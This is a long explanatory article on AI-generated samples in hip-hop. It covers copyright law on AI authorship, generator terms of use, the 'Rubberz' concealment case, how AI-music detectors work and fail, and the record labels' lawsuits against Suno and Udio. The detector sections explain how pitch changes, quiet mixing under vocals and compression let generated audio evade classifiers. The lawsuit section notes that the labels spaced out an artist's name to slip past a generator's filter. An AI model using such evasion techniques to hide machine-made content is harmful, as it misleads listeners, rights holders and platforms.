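Billboard's account allows a rough estimate of Hatcher's share. In hip-hop, producers customarily get half of a song's publishing and lyricists get the other half. If Hatcher, Drake and Sexyy Red had divided the lyricists' half equally, Hatcher would have received a sixth of the composition, about 17 per cent. The actual split could be quite different.

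For an ordinary sample, Drake's side would also have needed permission to use the master recording, usually in return for an upfront fee and a royalty. "U My Everything" also uses Jamie Foxx's 1994 single "Infatuation", according to the song's encyclopedia entry, *U My Everything*. Foxx's recording had an owner, unlike Hatcher's.

Metro Boomin asked for nothing. Carter, Woodard's law partner, said that Metro Boomin hadn't created "BBL Drizzy" and that only Hatcher's version needed clearing, as long as the new song used only that version. But REVOLT described the beat in Drake's verse as Metro Boomin's instrumental. If the song did include his drums or other additions, he gave up a possible claim.

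The Decoder's *Drake's latest hit samples AI-generated music* called the deal a precedent. Negotiators can now use it as an example, but a private contract doesn't bind anyone else, and no judge reviewed this one. Woodard's opinion about the master deserves some weight because it cost his own client a possible fee. But his firm also represents producers, and he and Carter both expected free AI-generated masters to make producers' work cheaper.

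### Why a prompt is not enough

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (January 2025) supported Woodard's distinction between the words and the music. The Office registers copyrights and advises Congress. Its opinions influence judges but don't bind them.

The Office concluded that writing prompts does not by itself make someone the author of an AI system's output, given the technology generally available at the time. Copyright protects how a person expresses an idea, not the idea itself. A prompt such as "1972 soul ballad, electric piano, pleading falsetto" conveys ideas, and the system determines the melody, the chords and how the singer phrases each line. Universal Music Group compared the user to someone who asks a musician friend for "a pretty love song in a major key" and then claims to have co-written it.

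A longer prompt doesn't solve the problem. The Office prompted Google's Gemini for a picture of a cat in glasses and a robe, smoking a pipe and reading the Sunday newspaper, with detailed instructions about the lighting and focus. Gemini left out some of what the prompt requested, determined the cat's breed, pose and expression itself, and gave the cat a human hand. When the Office ran the same prompt again, it got a very different cat. According to Udio's own guide, one text description fits an infinite number of possible tracks.

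Trying hundreds of prompts and keeping the best result doesn't secure copyright either. The Copyright Office compared this to rolling dice again, and said that copyright rewards originality, not effort. The law professor Daniel Gervais argued that a person who goes to a gallery looking for a painting of an elephant at sunset, and finds one, has not painted it.

Pamela Samuelson, Christopher Jon Sprigman and Matthew Sag disagreed, arguing that a person who gives detailed enough instructions should count as the author if the result reflects that person's original conception. The Office accepted that future systems might give users enough control to count as authors. So the disagreement is partly about how closely a system follows instructions, which can change as the technology does.

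### Why Hatcher's words were different

Hatcher wrote the lyrics, and listeners can hear them in the result. The Office treats such material differently from an ordinary prompt. A person who puts their own copyrightable work into an AI system keeps the copyright in whatever part of it remains perceptible in the output.

The Office's example is *Rose Enigma*, which an artist made by giving an AI system a text prompt and a drawing of a mask with roses. The system turned the drawing into a realistic, three-dimensional image. The Office registered the outlines and arrangement the artist had drawn, but not the realistic lips, the lighting or the shadows. Hatcher's lyrics correspond to the drawing, and the singer and band that Udio generated correspond to the lips and shadows.

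However, he would have had little basis for charging Drake if Drake had sampled only the words "BBL Drizzy", because US copyright doesn't protect short phrases and Ross had coined this one.

The same principle could help a musician who wants to own more of a generated sample. Suppose a producer plays an original eight-bar chord progression and melody on a keyboard, uploads the recording and has a music generator render it in the style of a 1970s soul band. If the melody and chords are still clearly audible, the producer should own that part of the composition. But the producer could lose that claim if the system changes the upload too much. The Copyright Office refused to register a photograph that its owner had used AI to restyle after Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*, partly because the owner's work was not clearly visible in the result.

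### *Thaler v. Perlmutter*

The leading court decision on AI authorship concerns a picture called *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, applied to register the copyright in 2019, naming his AI system, the Creativity Machine, as the only author and himself as the owner. The Copyright Office refused because no human had created it, and Thaler sued.

In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, ruled against Thaler. The Copyright Act doesn't define "author", so Judge Patricia Millett looked at how the rest of the Act uses the word. A copyright normally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years. An author's widow or children can inherit certain rights, and an owner must sign a document to transfer a copyright. Millett concluded that together these provisions make sense only if the author is human. A company can own what its employees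 create, but a human must still create the work.

Thaler also argued that he was the author because he had built and used the machine. The judges didn't decide that point because he hadn't properly raised it before the Copyright Office. They added that people can copyright works they make with the help of AI.

The Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal on 2 March 2026 and gave no reasons (Bomboy, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*, 2026). That ended his case but did not make the ruling binding nationwide. The Court can still take up the question of human authorship in another case (Morgan Lewis, *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted*, 2026).

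The ruling means that Udio can't be the author of the music in "BBL Drizzy". Whether Hatcher could be depends on a point the judges left open. Jason Allen, an artist who used the image generator Midjourney, is testing that point in a federal court in Colorado. He argues that the Copyright Office applied the wrong legal standard when it refused to register his prizewinning picture despite his extensive work with the software. The case was still pending in July 2026, according to Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026).

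If Allen wins, people who guide a music generator in great detail might own some of the music it produces, and anyone sampling that music would have to ask them. For now, the Copyright Office's approach divides "BBL Drizzy" and "U My Everything" like this:

| Part | Who made it | US copyright |
|---|---|---|
| Words of "BBL Drizzy" | Hatcher | Hatcher's |
| Melody, chords and arrangement of "BBL Drizzy" | Udio | None |
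| Recording of "BBL Drizzy", including the voice | Udio | None |
| Anything Metro Boomin added | Metro Boomin | Protected if original enough |
| New words, vocals and music in "U My Everything" | The rappers and producers | Protected |

A producer could sample an instrumental passage of "BBL Drizzy" for free, but would need Hatcher's permission to sample a passage that includes his lyrics, even though nobody owns the recording.

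Other countries may divide the rights differently. In 2023 the Beijing Internet Court decided that a man owned an image he had made with more than 150 prompts and later adjustments. When the Copyright Office published its report, the United Kingdom had a law protecting computer-generated works with no human author, although no court had applied it to AI. A loop that is free to copy in the United States might therefore have an owner elsewhere.

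### A loop that anyone can copy

Most producers who generate a soul sample don't write lyrics for it. They don't have to pay anyone for the sample, but they don't own any of it until they add something themselves.

The finished rap song is still protected. The Copyright Office gives the example of a film with AI-generated special effects, which is copyrightable as a whole even if the effects alone are not. In a rap song, the copyright would cover the rapper's words and performance, and any drums and bass that people created. *Songwriting 2.0*, a law review article, considers a song built on an AI-generated bass riff and likewise concludes that ownership would cover only the protectable elements of the final work.

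Protection also depends on what the producer does to the loop. Cutting it into twenty pieces and rearranging them could be creative enough to protect the arrangement. Repeating four bars unchanged probably wouldn't be, and the Office says combining only two or three elements is generally not enough.

If a rap hit opens with four bars of an unaltered AI-generated loop before the drums and vocals enter, another producer could copy those bars and build a competing song on them, and the first producer would have no good copyright claim. Trying to extract the loop from under the rapper's voice would be riskier, because it would also mean copying protected parts of the record.

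A composed sample can also turn up in several songs, as Kingsway's "Vibez" did, but its composer can charge for each use, while nobody can charge for a generated loop. If producers in 2050 sample the loop from a 2026 hit, its makers won't be paid the way Syl Johnson was for "Different Strokes".

Beginners and producers of throwaway beats may not mind the lack of copyright, which is an advantage to them because they want to use the loop and have no plans to license it. In *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025), Shira Perlmutter, then head of the U.S. Copyright Office, said that protecting expression determined by a machine would undermine the goals of copyright. But denying protection also makes generated loops cheaper to use than loops musicians compose. Carter said using another producer's loop can cost 5 to 10 per cent or more from the producer's side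 of the publishing. She expected producers to use AI to avoid that payment, and thought people who make loops for a living had the most to worry about.

People can also dispute who made a song that no one owns. Soon after Hatcher made his deal, he was trying to get "BBL Drizzy" back on Spotify, which had removed it after a man in Australia claimed to have made the song 12 years earlier. Udio had confirmed to Billboard that its records showed Hatcher making the song there, but Spotify wanted the two men to settle the dispute themselves. Producers who keep their prompts and account records will at least have some evidence if someone else claims their song.

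### Registering the song

An American songwriter or record company generally has to register a copyright before suing over it. In March 2023, the Copyright Office issued guidance that applicants should disclose AI-generated material if a work contains more than a trivial amount of it, and briefly describe what the human author contributed. By January 2025, the Office had registered hundreds of works containing AI-generated material.

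The application for a rap song over a generated loop might claim the lyrics, vocal performance, drum programming and bass line, and exclude "AI-generated electric piano and background vocals". The registration would then cover only the claimed parts.

Allen did not mention AI in his application, but the Office already knew about the picture because it had won a prize at the Colorado State Fair, according to The Fashion Law's *Copyright Office Doubles Down on AI Authorship Stance in the Midjourney Case*. Few generated samples are that famous, so the Office would usually have no reason to suspect one. The omission is more likely to surface in a lawsuit, where a US court can disregard a registration if the applicant knowingly gave false information that would have led the Office to refuse it.

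That rule fits badly with the "don't ask, don't tell" habits that Rolling Stone described. If a producer hides the source of a loop, the rapper and the record company end up filing an inaccurate application. They can argue that they didn't know, but they would have to do so while suing somebody else.

### What Suno and Udio give their users

A music generator's terms of use set out what users may do with the output and can stop the company from claiming it, but they can't create a copyright that the law does not recognise.

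Hunter Hillman, head of product at the technology company Daydream, explains in Hypebot's *Why AI Song Generators Don’t Grant Copyright* (2026) that Suno transfers whatever rights it has in a song to the user if they made it on a paid plan (Pro or Premier). Suno doesn't promise "that any copyright will vest in any Output", so a subscriber could receive all of Suno's rights and still own no copyright in the song. Someone who made a loop on a free account can't rely on the transfer.

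Suno used to tell subscribers that they owned their songs. Hillman reports that it dropped that wording after settling a lawsuit with Warner Music and now describes subscribers' rights as a perpetual licence for commercial use. He concludes that Suno "remains the author" and might one day claim royalties from songs that contain its output. Suno can't be the author under *Thaler*, because a company can be the legal author only of something a human created. A royalty claim is hard to reconcile with the transfer of rights that he describes, though a company can also demand money under a contract. A producer with a hit would want a lawyer to read the terms in force on the day they made the loop.

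When Udio settled with Universal Music in October 2025, it stopped letting users download their songs, so producers could no longer build beats on new loops from the service. Under that restriction, Hatcher could have made "BBL Drizzy" on Udio but could not have downloaded it to post elsewhere.

### Promises to record companies, film-makers and insurers

Record companies' contracts with producers commonly require the producer to promise that the music is original and infringes nobody's rights. The producer often agrees to cover the company's losses if that promise is false. The company also expects to receive the full copyright in the music it pays for.

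A producer who uses a generated loop didn't compose it, can't transfer a copyright that doesn't exist, and can't check whether the loop copies an older song. Suno gives the producer no guarantee to pass on to the record company. If a songwriter sues, the producer may have to pay. The safest course is to disclose the loop and agree on an exception in writing, but a producer who fears losing the job has a reason not to disclose it.

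The same questions come up when someone wants to use the song in a film or an advertisement. Music supervisors, who choose and license music for them, need a "chain of title", a record of who created the song and how each right reached its current owner. Film and television producers commonly buy insurance against copyright claims, and insurers expect the production to have cleared its music.

Chris Castle, who writes the blog Music Tech Policy, argues in Hypebot's *Why AI Tracks Put Music Supervisors in an Impossible Position* (2026) that AI-generated tracks break this system. He says supervisors receive more and more of them, mostly under false names or through music libraries that reveal little about where a track came from. An old sample usually has identifiable owners, he writes, but finding out which recordings went into a generated track may take an expensive lawsuit. He thinks insurability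 is perhaps the most significant problem for supervisors.

Castle is a fierce critic of AI companies and calls their training data "stolen goods". He is also writing about whole AI-generated tracks. A rap song with a generated loop has a known rapper, known songwriters and usually a record company, so the gap in its chain of title is smaller. "BBL Drizzy" was better documented than most generated samples will be, with a named lyricist, a signed deal and Udio's record of who made it. But Hatcher could license only his lyrics, and he could not guarantee that no musician whose recordings Udio had trained on would object.

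A rapper who uses a doubtful loop to save the $4,000 to $20,000 cost of clearing an old record could lose a much larger advertising deal. The music manager Niki Zahedi told Roytburg that one of her clients had earned $200,000 from a jingle that aired across the United States.

A producer can gain some copyright protection by paying musicians to replay the generated loop before the song comes out. If the loop doesn't copy an older song, the producer doesn't need permission, because nobody owns its composition. The new recording would have human performers and a master that somebody can own, but other people could still reuse the melody.

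## "Rubberz": why hidden use is hard to detect

Willonius Hatcher said openly that he had made "BBL Drizzy" with Udio, but the Los Angeles rapper Fenix Flexin spent about two months denying that his single "Rubberz", released on 5 June 2026, was AI-generated. The song is 1980s-style synth-pop with British-accented singing, not sample-based hip-hop, so it isn't an example of what Young Guru described. It is still an unusually well-documented case of a rapper concealing his use of a music generator, and it shows how much evidence it can take to get an admission.

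### From denial to admission

Listeners suspected AI before the release because of snippets Flexin had posted. When an interviewer asked him about the suspicion on 2 June, he neither confirmed nor denied it. He said he understood it because the music was "so far left", and that his father had played music like it. After the release, he denied in Instagram comments that the song was AI-generated, according to Stereogum's *Fenix Flexin Denies Viral Song "Rubberz" Is AI-Generated* (2026).

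At the end of July the producer Medasin posted a video arguing that Flexin had used Treblo, a little-known music generator. Treblo was called Sonauto until two days before "Rubberz" came out, and one of Flexin's early snippets had "Sonauto" in its file name. Medasin also used Treblo to generate songs with a similar sound and lyrics. The file name is stronger evidence than these similarities, since many unrelated songs share stock phrases.

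Flexin answered by posting what he said were the song's stems (the separate vocal, bass, drum and instrument tracks). Medasin replied that Flexin had run a Treblo song through a stem separator and layered his own vocals underneath to make it look real. Flexin deleted the post within hours, as Stereogum's *Fenix Flexin Responds To Viral Breakdown Claiming "Rubberz" Is "Fully" AI-Generated* (2026) reports.

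On 3 August Treblo released a classifier that recognises its own output. Stereogum's *Fenix Flexin's "Rubberz" Seemingly Confirmed As AI-Generated By Treblo Exec* (2026) describes running the song through it and getting "Very likely Treblo". By then "Rubberz" had reached number 58 on the Billboard Hot 100, the main US singles chart. Treblo says the classifier wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 10,000 songs made without its model, but the company has an interest in claiming the song because a hit is good publicity. Its co-founder Ryan Tremblay said only that someone "appears to have used our model", so he may not have traced the song to a user's account.

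A few days later, Flexin told a fan that he "never said I didn't use AI" and that it "had nun to do with the recording process", according to *One of the Songs of the Summer Was Made With AI* (Catlin, 2026). He added that he hadn't known what the app was until the song was mixed and people started commenting. But people were commenting before the song's release, and his Instagram denial came after the release. He didn't say which parts of the song Treblo had generated, so Medasin's claim that it was "fully" AI-generated goes further than what he admitted.

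A generated soul loop would give listeners far fewer clues. Flexin's fans noticed a strange voice and a sudden change of genre, but a rapper's usual voice over a soul loop sounds like any other rap song. Project files would not help much either. A producer could show real drum and vocal tracks, and the loop would be a single finished piece of audio, just like a sample from an old record.

### Tyga and Ye

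The rapper Tyga has spoken openly about using AI on his 2026 album *$tarface*. He compared it to Auto-Tune, the pitch-correction software, and said the vocals were all his own. Catlin reports that Tyga said he had kept quiet earlier because "it's similar to a magician explaining how he does his tricks". So even a fairly open artist may disclose AI use too late for anyone counting AI-assisted songs when they are released.

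Ye, by contrast, posted "BULLY ON THE WAY NO AI" days before his album *Bully* came out in March 2026. A freelance producer has since sued, alleging that he did AI vocal work on *Bully* and the earlier *Vultures 2* and was never paid. According to Simpson, in *Producer claims Kanye did use AI on Bully*, the producer says he made at least 13 custom voice models and more than 400 vocal generations for *Vultures 2*, then did further AI vocal production for *Bully*. He wants $110,000 in compensation and a similar amount under a Los Angeles law that protects freelancers.

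These are allegations in a dispute over pay, and they concern vocals, not samples. If they are true, Ye's secret came out because he relied on a specialist who later wanted to be paid. A producer who generates a loop alone, on a monthly subscription, has no collaborator who could reveal it.

### How detectors work

Many music generators use a decoder to turn their predicted numbers into sound. It contains layers called transposed convolutions, which each turn one value into several. Each layer repeats the same operation at fixed intervals, which leaves faint peaks at particular frequencies. Software can measure these peaks even though listeners don't notice them.

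*How Much AI Is in This Track?* (Garcia de la Cruz, López-Ayala and colleagues, 2026) gives the frequency of such a peak as the audio's sampling rate divided by twice the layer's stride. The stride is the number of output values for each input value. At 48,000 samples a second and a stride of 4, the peak is at 6,000 hertz.

Deezer's published method measures these peaks directly. Other detectors are neural networks that learn the differences between human and AI-generated songs from many spectrograms, which are pictures of how strong each frequency is at each moment. Both kinds do extremely well on complete, unaltered songs. In *Detection of AI-generated stems within hybrid human-AI music* (Rigaud, Meseguer-Brocal and colleagues, 2026), Deezer researchers reproduced the company's peak-based detector and reported that it caught 99.8 per cent of artificial tracks with no false positives.

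The well-known detectors nevertheless failed to flag "Rubberz". The most likely reason is that the peaks depend on the decoder's design, so a detector developed for Suno and Udio may miss a song from Treblo. Deezer's earlier paper *AI-Generated Music Detection and its Challenges* (2025) warned that a detector might not work on generators it wasn't trained on. Quicksilver, a free tool from the University of Chicago, looks particularly for traces of Suno and Udio, according to UChicago News' *Is that song AI-generated?* Flexin's added vocals and the final mix may also have obscured Treblo's traces.

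A detector can learn to recognise a generator's songs once its makers have examples of them. ACRCloud's *AI Music Detection*, the documentation for a commercial detector, reports 97.7 per cent accuracy on Treblo songs and 99.7 per cent on Suno songs. It reports overall rates of 0.08 per cent for false positives and 0.12 per cent for missed AI songs. ACRCloud measured all these figures on its own test collection. The page describes Treblo as "previously sonauto", so it was written after the name change, and ACRCloud might have started detecting Treblo songs only after "Rubberz" was released.

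Some detectors can identify songs from generators they weren't trained on. In *MUSEBENCH*, Liu, Meerza and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on the output of all but one of their generators and tested them on the one left out. Several spectrogram networks often kept a balanced accuracy (the average of the shares of AI songs and human songs classified correctly) above 95 per cent. Deezer's method was unstable and missed many songs from some generators.

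### What editing does to the traces

Producers usually alter the samples they use. Raising the pitch by two semitones multiplies every frequency by about 1.12, which moves a peak from 6,000 hertz to roughly 6,730, where a detector may not check for one. *Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection* (2026) explains that stretching audio in time changes the strength of the peaks but not their position, while the resampling step in pitch-shifting moves them all. Producers have sped up soul records for decades because they like the sound, so they could evade a detector unintentionally.

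Liu and colleagues tested 11 detectors on a collection of more than 361,000 tracks. The table shows four of them: Deezer's method, two spectrogram networks (AST and ResNet18) and a commercial service, Ircam Amplify. The first three columns of figures give the share of AI tracks missed, and the last gives the share of human songs wrongly flagged.

| Detector | Missed after MP3 conversion | Missed after pitch or time changes | Missed when AI remixed human music | Unfamiliar human songs flagged |
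|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deezer's method | 12.3% | 93.6% | 36.8% | 5.6% |
| AST | 24.9% | 4.2% | 4.8% | 20.2% |
| ResNet18 | 0.9% | 11.3% | 0% | Over 40% |
| Ircam Amplify | 63.6% | 42.1% | 39.6% | Not reported |

ResNet18's results look excellent in every column except the last. The human songs in that column came from an online archive and were all uploaded before 2010, so modern music generators didn't make them. Recordings from 1971 might confuse a detector just as badly, though Liu and colleagues did not test old soul records separately.

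The newer detector in *Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection* handles pitch changes better. Pitch changes lower its scores for AI songs, but those scores mostly stay above its scores for human songs, so a lower cut-off might catch many of the AI songs it misses.

Editing can also make human music look AI-generated. *Distinguishing AI-Generated Music from Edited Audio as a Hard-Negative Robustness Task* (2026) compared AI-generated versions of songs with edited versions and found that detectors struggled significantly with the edited ones. Stem separators are a particular concern because many producers now use them on real records. Rigaud and colleagues note that a separator built from similar layers can leave similar traces, although this did not seem to affect their results. A detector might therefore flag a cleared sample of a real soul single as AI-generated.

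### A loop under a human voice

A rap song over a generated loop mixes AI and human sound. Detectors that exceed 99 per cent accuracy on fully generated tracks struggle with such mixtures, according to *A Stem-Agnostic Approach to Hybrid AI Music Detection* (2026).

Rigaud and colleagues came closest to testing this kind of song. They took 150 songs and ran either the vocals or the accompaniment through a neural codec, software that compresses audio into numbers and decodes it again. This left traces like a music generator's without changing the music. They then mixed the processed part with the untouched one at several volumes:

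| Mixture | Processed part 12 decibels quieter | Original balance | Processed part 12 decibels louder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human vocals, "AI" accompaniment | 97% flagged | 99% flagged | 100% flagged |
| "AI" vocals, human accompaniment | 12% flagged | 55% flagged | 89% flagged |

The top row may overstate how easily the detector would find a generated loop in a typical rap beat. In that test, the drums had gone through the codec with the rest of the accompaniment, but a hip-hop producer usually adds new drums to the loop. The detector works between 5,000 and 16,000 hertz, where cymbals and other percussion are strong. If the loop is only an electric piano and a voice, the real hi-hats could cover most of its traces, and the result might be nearer the bottom row. Rigaud and colleagues also left out mastering.

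Garcia de la Cruz and colleagues varied the amount of AI more finely. They applied the same codec technique to individual instruments in 240 songs, built 21,212 mixtures, and calculated what share of each mixture's sound energy came from the processed parts. Energy rises with the square of amplitude, so a loop with half the amplitude of the rest of the mix contributes only a fifth of the total energy.

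Their neural network was over 99 per cent accurate on unmixed tracks. When AI-generated audio made up less than half of a mix's energy, the median score was only about 0.05 on a scale from 0 (human) to 1 (AI). The score approached 0.97 only when the AI share passed 90 per cent. Drums and guitar were the easiest instruments to detect and bass and vocals the hardest, so a quiet loop of a generated soul singer would probably pass as human.

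The same researchers then trained a network to estimate the AI share instead of giving a yes-or-no answer, and its average error was 7.6 percentage points. Such an estimate would suit hip-hop much better, but they trained and tested the network on one codec's output, not on music from an actual generator.

López-Ayala, Cabello and colleagues (*AI-generated music detection in broadcast monitoring*, 2026) did use real Suno output, which they mixed with speech to imitate television. They scored detectors with F1, which combines the share of AI music caught with the share of flags that are correct. The best detector overall scored 89 per cent on music alone and 56 per cent where speech and music were about equally loud. Rap vocals fit the beat more closely than a presenter's voice fits background music, so these scores may not apply exactly to rap.

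The best place to test a rap song may therefore be an introduction where the loop plays alone. The clip can be short. Rigaud and colleagues' detector caught 99.1 per cent of AI-generated two-second clips with 0.5 per cent false positives, and 96.9 per cent of one-second clips with 2 per cent. Pitch changes made by the producer would still be a problem.

### Correcting a detected share

Suppose a researcher runs a detector over a large sample of sample-based rap songs and it flags 20 per cent. Some flags are false, and some songs with generated samples go unflagged. If the researcher knows how often each error happens, a formula corrects for both:

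**true share = (detected share − false positive rate) / (detection rate − false positive rate)**

The detection rate is the share of songs with generated samples that the detector flags. The detected share equals the true share multiplied by the detection rate, plus the remaining share multiplied by the false positive rate. Solving for the true share gives the formula above.

With 2 per cent false positives and a 90 per cent detection rate, the true share is 0.18 divided by 0.88, or about 20 per cent. With a 40 per cent detection rate, it is 0.18 divided by 0.38, or about 47 per cent. For example, if 474 of 1,000 songs contain generated samples, this second detector flags about 190 of them and about 10 of the other 526, for a total of about 200.

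| Detection rate | False positive rate | True share if the detector flags 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2% | 20% |
| 40% | 2% | 47% |
| 35% | 2% | 55% |
| 40% | 10% | 33% |
| 40% | 20% | 0% |

So the same result could support Guru's "more than half", contradict it, or consist entirely of false alarms. In Liu and colleagues' test, the detector Ircam Amplify caught 71 per cent of the unaltered AI tracks, and their other figures imply a false positive rate of about 2.3 per cent. If it flagged 20 per cent of rap songs, the true share would be about 26 per cent. After MP3 conversion it caught only 36 per cent, which would raise the estimate to 52 per cent if the false positive rate stayed the same.

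A weak detector also magnifies the uncertainty from testing a limited number of songs. If 20 per cent of 400 songs are flagged, the usual margin of error is about 4 percentage points. Dividing by 0.38 widens it to about 10 points, so an estimate of 47 per cent has a range of about 37 to 57 per cent. Testing 2,000 songs would cut the margin to about 5 points.

### What a credible test would need

A researcher would first need a written definition of sample-based hip-hop and a random selection of qualifying songs from a stated period, rather than a playlist of suspicious ones. The researcher would also have to decide whether to count songs equally or weight them by streams.

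Measuring the detector's error rates on sample-based hip-hop is harder. Producers could make several hundred test songs with AI-generated loops, changing the pitch, chopping the audio and adding drums and a rapper as they normally would. They would also need to make a matching set with old records, replays and composed samples, some of them run through a stem separator. After mastering and compressing all the songs in the usual way, the researcher could run the detector on them and put its error rates into the formula.

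The test songs would have to come from many generators, because nobody knows which ones producers use. For example, a detector might catch 60 per cent of loops from Suno and 10 per cent from smaller services. If four-fifths of generated loops come from Suno, it would catch 50 per cent overall. If only one-fifth do, it would catch 20 per cent. If the detector flagged 20 per cent of songs and had a false positive rate of 2 per cent, the true share of songs with generated loops would be about 38 per cent in the first case and 100 per cent in the second.

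The researcher could check the result by promising some of the songs' producers anonymity and asking for their project files and generator account histories. Music generator companies could also run classifiers like Treblo's over the same songs. If the classifiers had very few false positives, the share of songs they flagged would be a minimum for the true share, even if many edited loops went undetected.

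### Disclosure and chart rules

Detectors are needed because artists don't reliably declare their use of AI, yet the music business still depends largely on them to do so. Deezer is an exception. In June 2025, it became the first major streaming service to detect and tag AI music itself, according to an NPR report carried by Michigan Public (2025). Its tags are for fully generated songs. Evidence from Rigaud and colleagues suggests that this type of detector could either miss a rap song that uses a generated loop or wrongly treat the whole song as AI-generated.

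YouTube also flags AI-generated music. Spotify does not, according to 404 Media's *Spotify's AI Problem Is So Bad*, so outsiders have set up their own trackers. Spotify's protections concentrate on impersonation and spam, categories that don't include a generated soul loop on a rapper's own song. It said in October 2025 that it had removed 75 million "spammy" tracks in a year (Michigan Public).

In July 2026 Universal, Sony and Warner proposed three conditions that a song using AI must meet to appear on official charts. ArtistDirect's *Major Record Labels Push Global Chart Rules to Exclude Unlicensed AI Music* (2026) reports that the AI tool must have a licence for the copyrighted music in its training data, a human must be the song's main creator, and the song's streams must be free of manipulation. Houghton's *Majors and Indies Unite for Global AI Music Chart Standards* (2026) reports that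 leading independent labels joined them and also want industry-wide standards for recording AI use in a song's data. The international trade body IFPI set these principles, and their rollout includes the official charts for 13 countries in the Middle East and North Africa (Mixmag MENA's *IFPI sets new principles for AI-generated music to qualify for official charts*).

Australia's record industry association changed its chart rules in August to exclude wholly AI-generated tracks but still admit music that is "substantially human made" (McGuirk, 2026, *Australia bans AI-generated music*). A rapper's own verses over a generated loop would probably qualify.

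Billboard has ranked AI-generated music on at least two charts. In 2025, the year before "Rubberz" reached the Hot 100, a virtual artist called Breaking Rust had a number one on the magazine's Country Digital Song Sales chart with "Walk My Walk". According to ArtistDirect, about a thousand sales are enough to appear on that chart.

A guest columnist in Hypebot's *The AI Chart Rules Ask if a Record Is Human* (2026) objects that the new rules cover AI-generated recordings but ignore AI-assisted songwriting, and calls the gap unenforceable. For example, if a producer generates a soul loop and hires a band to replay it, the recording is human-made even though AI composed the music.

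The licensing condition could affect generated samples more than the rule about human creation does. A song with a human rapper, human drums and a loop from an unlicensed generator could count as mainly human-made and still be ineligible. But to exclude it, the chart's compilers would have to know where the loop came from, and the producer may be the only person who knows.

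## The record companies against Suno and Udio, and the licences that followed

Record companies want charts to exclude songs made with unlicensed AI because Suno and Udio trained their music generators on recordings they had not licensed. The record companies argue that a generated soul loop takes from old records even when it copies no melody, because Suno or Udio had to copy those records to train the system that imitates them.

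Universal, Sony and Warner sued Suno in Massachusetts and Udio in New York in June 2024. The recordings at issue included the Temptations' "My Girl" and James Brown's "I Got You (I Feel Good)", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Major record labels sue AI companies for allegedly stealing copyrighted music* (2024). Both lawsuits are about copying masters for training. The record companies use Suno's songs as evidence of what it copied. For now, they don't claim that the songs themselves infringe the masters, which would be hard to argue because section 114(b) permits imitation.

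### Prompts that returned old songs

Neither company had published a list of its training music, so the record companies looked for evidence in the output. They described a famous record by its decade, genre and singer, typed in its lyrics and listened for the original melody.

UMG Recordings, Capitol Records and Sony Music Entertainment's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) describes the tests on Suno. For B.B. King's "The Thrill Is Gone", the prompt included "king of the blues, electric guitar, gritty confident voice, 1969". Six of the resulting songs resemble King's record, and in one, the title phrase has the same pitches as in King's third repetition of it. Another Suno song sets "I knew that I would now" to James Brown's melody, and 29 outputs resemble Chuck Berry's "Johnny B. Goode".

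To get "My Girl" from Udio, the record companies used the prompt "my tempting 1964 girl smokey sing hitsville soul pop", according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2024). The prompt hints at the Temptations' name, the song's title, its co-writer Smokey Robinson and Hitsville, the Motown studio. When the companies added the group's lyrics, Udio produced a song called "Sunshine Melody" that they described as instantly recognisable. To get a Mariah Carey song, they typed her name with spaces between the letters, according to *Music Industry Sues AI Startups*, presumably to get past a filter.

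A producer looking for an anonymous loop is much less likely to get a famous melody. The record companies say only that their test "sometimes reveals" a training recording. Lyrics fix the number of syllables in each line and suggest a rhythm, but they contain no pitches, so the melodies probably came from the training music. They could have come from cover versions, in which case Suno would have trained on the song without necessarily copying the record company's own master.

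Cover versions are a less likely explanation for one hip-hop example. Producers often put a short spoken or musical "tag" on their beats to identify themselves. One Suno song began with the producer CashMoneyAP's tag, although the prompt didn't mention him. A cover would rarely include the tag, so Suno very likely trained on his beats.

The record companies no longer have to rely on such clues. Suno admitted in court that it had trained on "tens of millions" of recordings and that these "presumably" included the companies' own. After gaining access to the training data, Universal and Sony searched it with Audible Magic, a service that identifies recordings from their audio, and listed 61,026 of their recordings. They called these "only a small fraction" of the matches, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Why a fight over 61,000 recordings could shape the future*.

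### The Suno leak

In July 2026 a journalist's report on hacked source code gave outsiders a more detailed view. The code appears to date from 2023 and 2024. 404 Media's *Hack Reveals Suno AI Music Generator Scraped YouTube, Deezer, and Genius* gives the hours of audio that Suno's programmers had noted beside each dataset:

| Dataset in the code | Apparent source | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| ytm_tagged | YouTube Music | 152,162 |
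| youtube_music | YouTube Music | 113,879 |
| pond5_music | Pond5, a stock music library | 62,117 |
| imslp | International Music Score Library Project | 19,514 |
| genius_hq | Genius, a lyrics website | 17,615 |
| deezer | Deezer | 12,287 |
| jamendo | Jamendo, a music licensing platform | 3,726 |
| free sound | Freesound, a library of sound clips | 410 |
| musescore_lyrics | MuseScore, a sheet music website | 103 |

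If the datasets don't overlap, they add up to about 382,000 hours, or nearly 44 years of continuous audio. About 70 per cent came from YouTube Music, and another file listed 2,013,545 clips from the same source. If those are the clips in the 113,879 hours, they average about three minutes 24 seconds, which would mean Suno was copying whole songs rather than short excerpts.

Even so, 382,000 hours would hold fewer than six million four-minute songs, far short of the "tens of millions" of recordings that Suno has admitted using, so the leaked notes probably cover only part of the collection. The dataset names don't indicate genre, so they don't show how much soul or funk Suno copied. Pond5, a library listed in the table, sells affordable music to film-makers and other customers, so Suno also trained on the work of people whose business resembles that of sample composers.

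Suno replied that the code was outdated and no longer in use, and that it had already disclosed training on "publicly available music files". It had earlier told the court that it respected paywalls and passwords. Music Business Worldwide's *Suno scraped YouTube, Deezer to train AI, hacked code reveals* points out that Deezer and Pond5 both charge for access. This casts some doubt on what Suno told the court, but 404 Media could not tell from the files how Suno had obtained audio from services other than YouTube.

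### Musicians look themselves up

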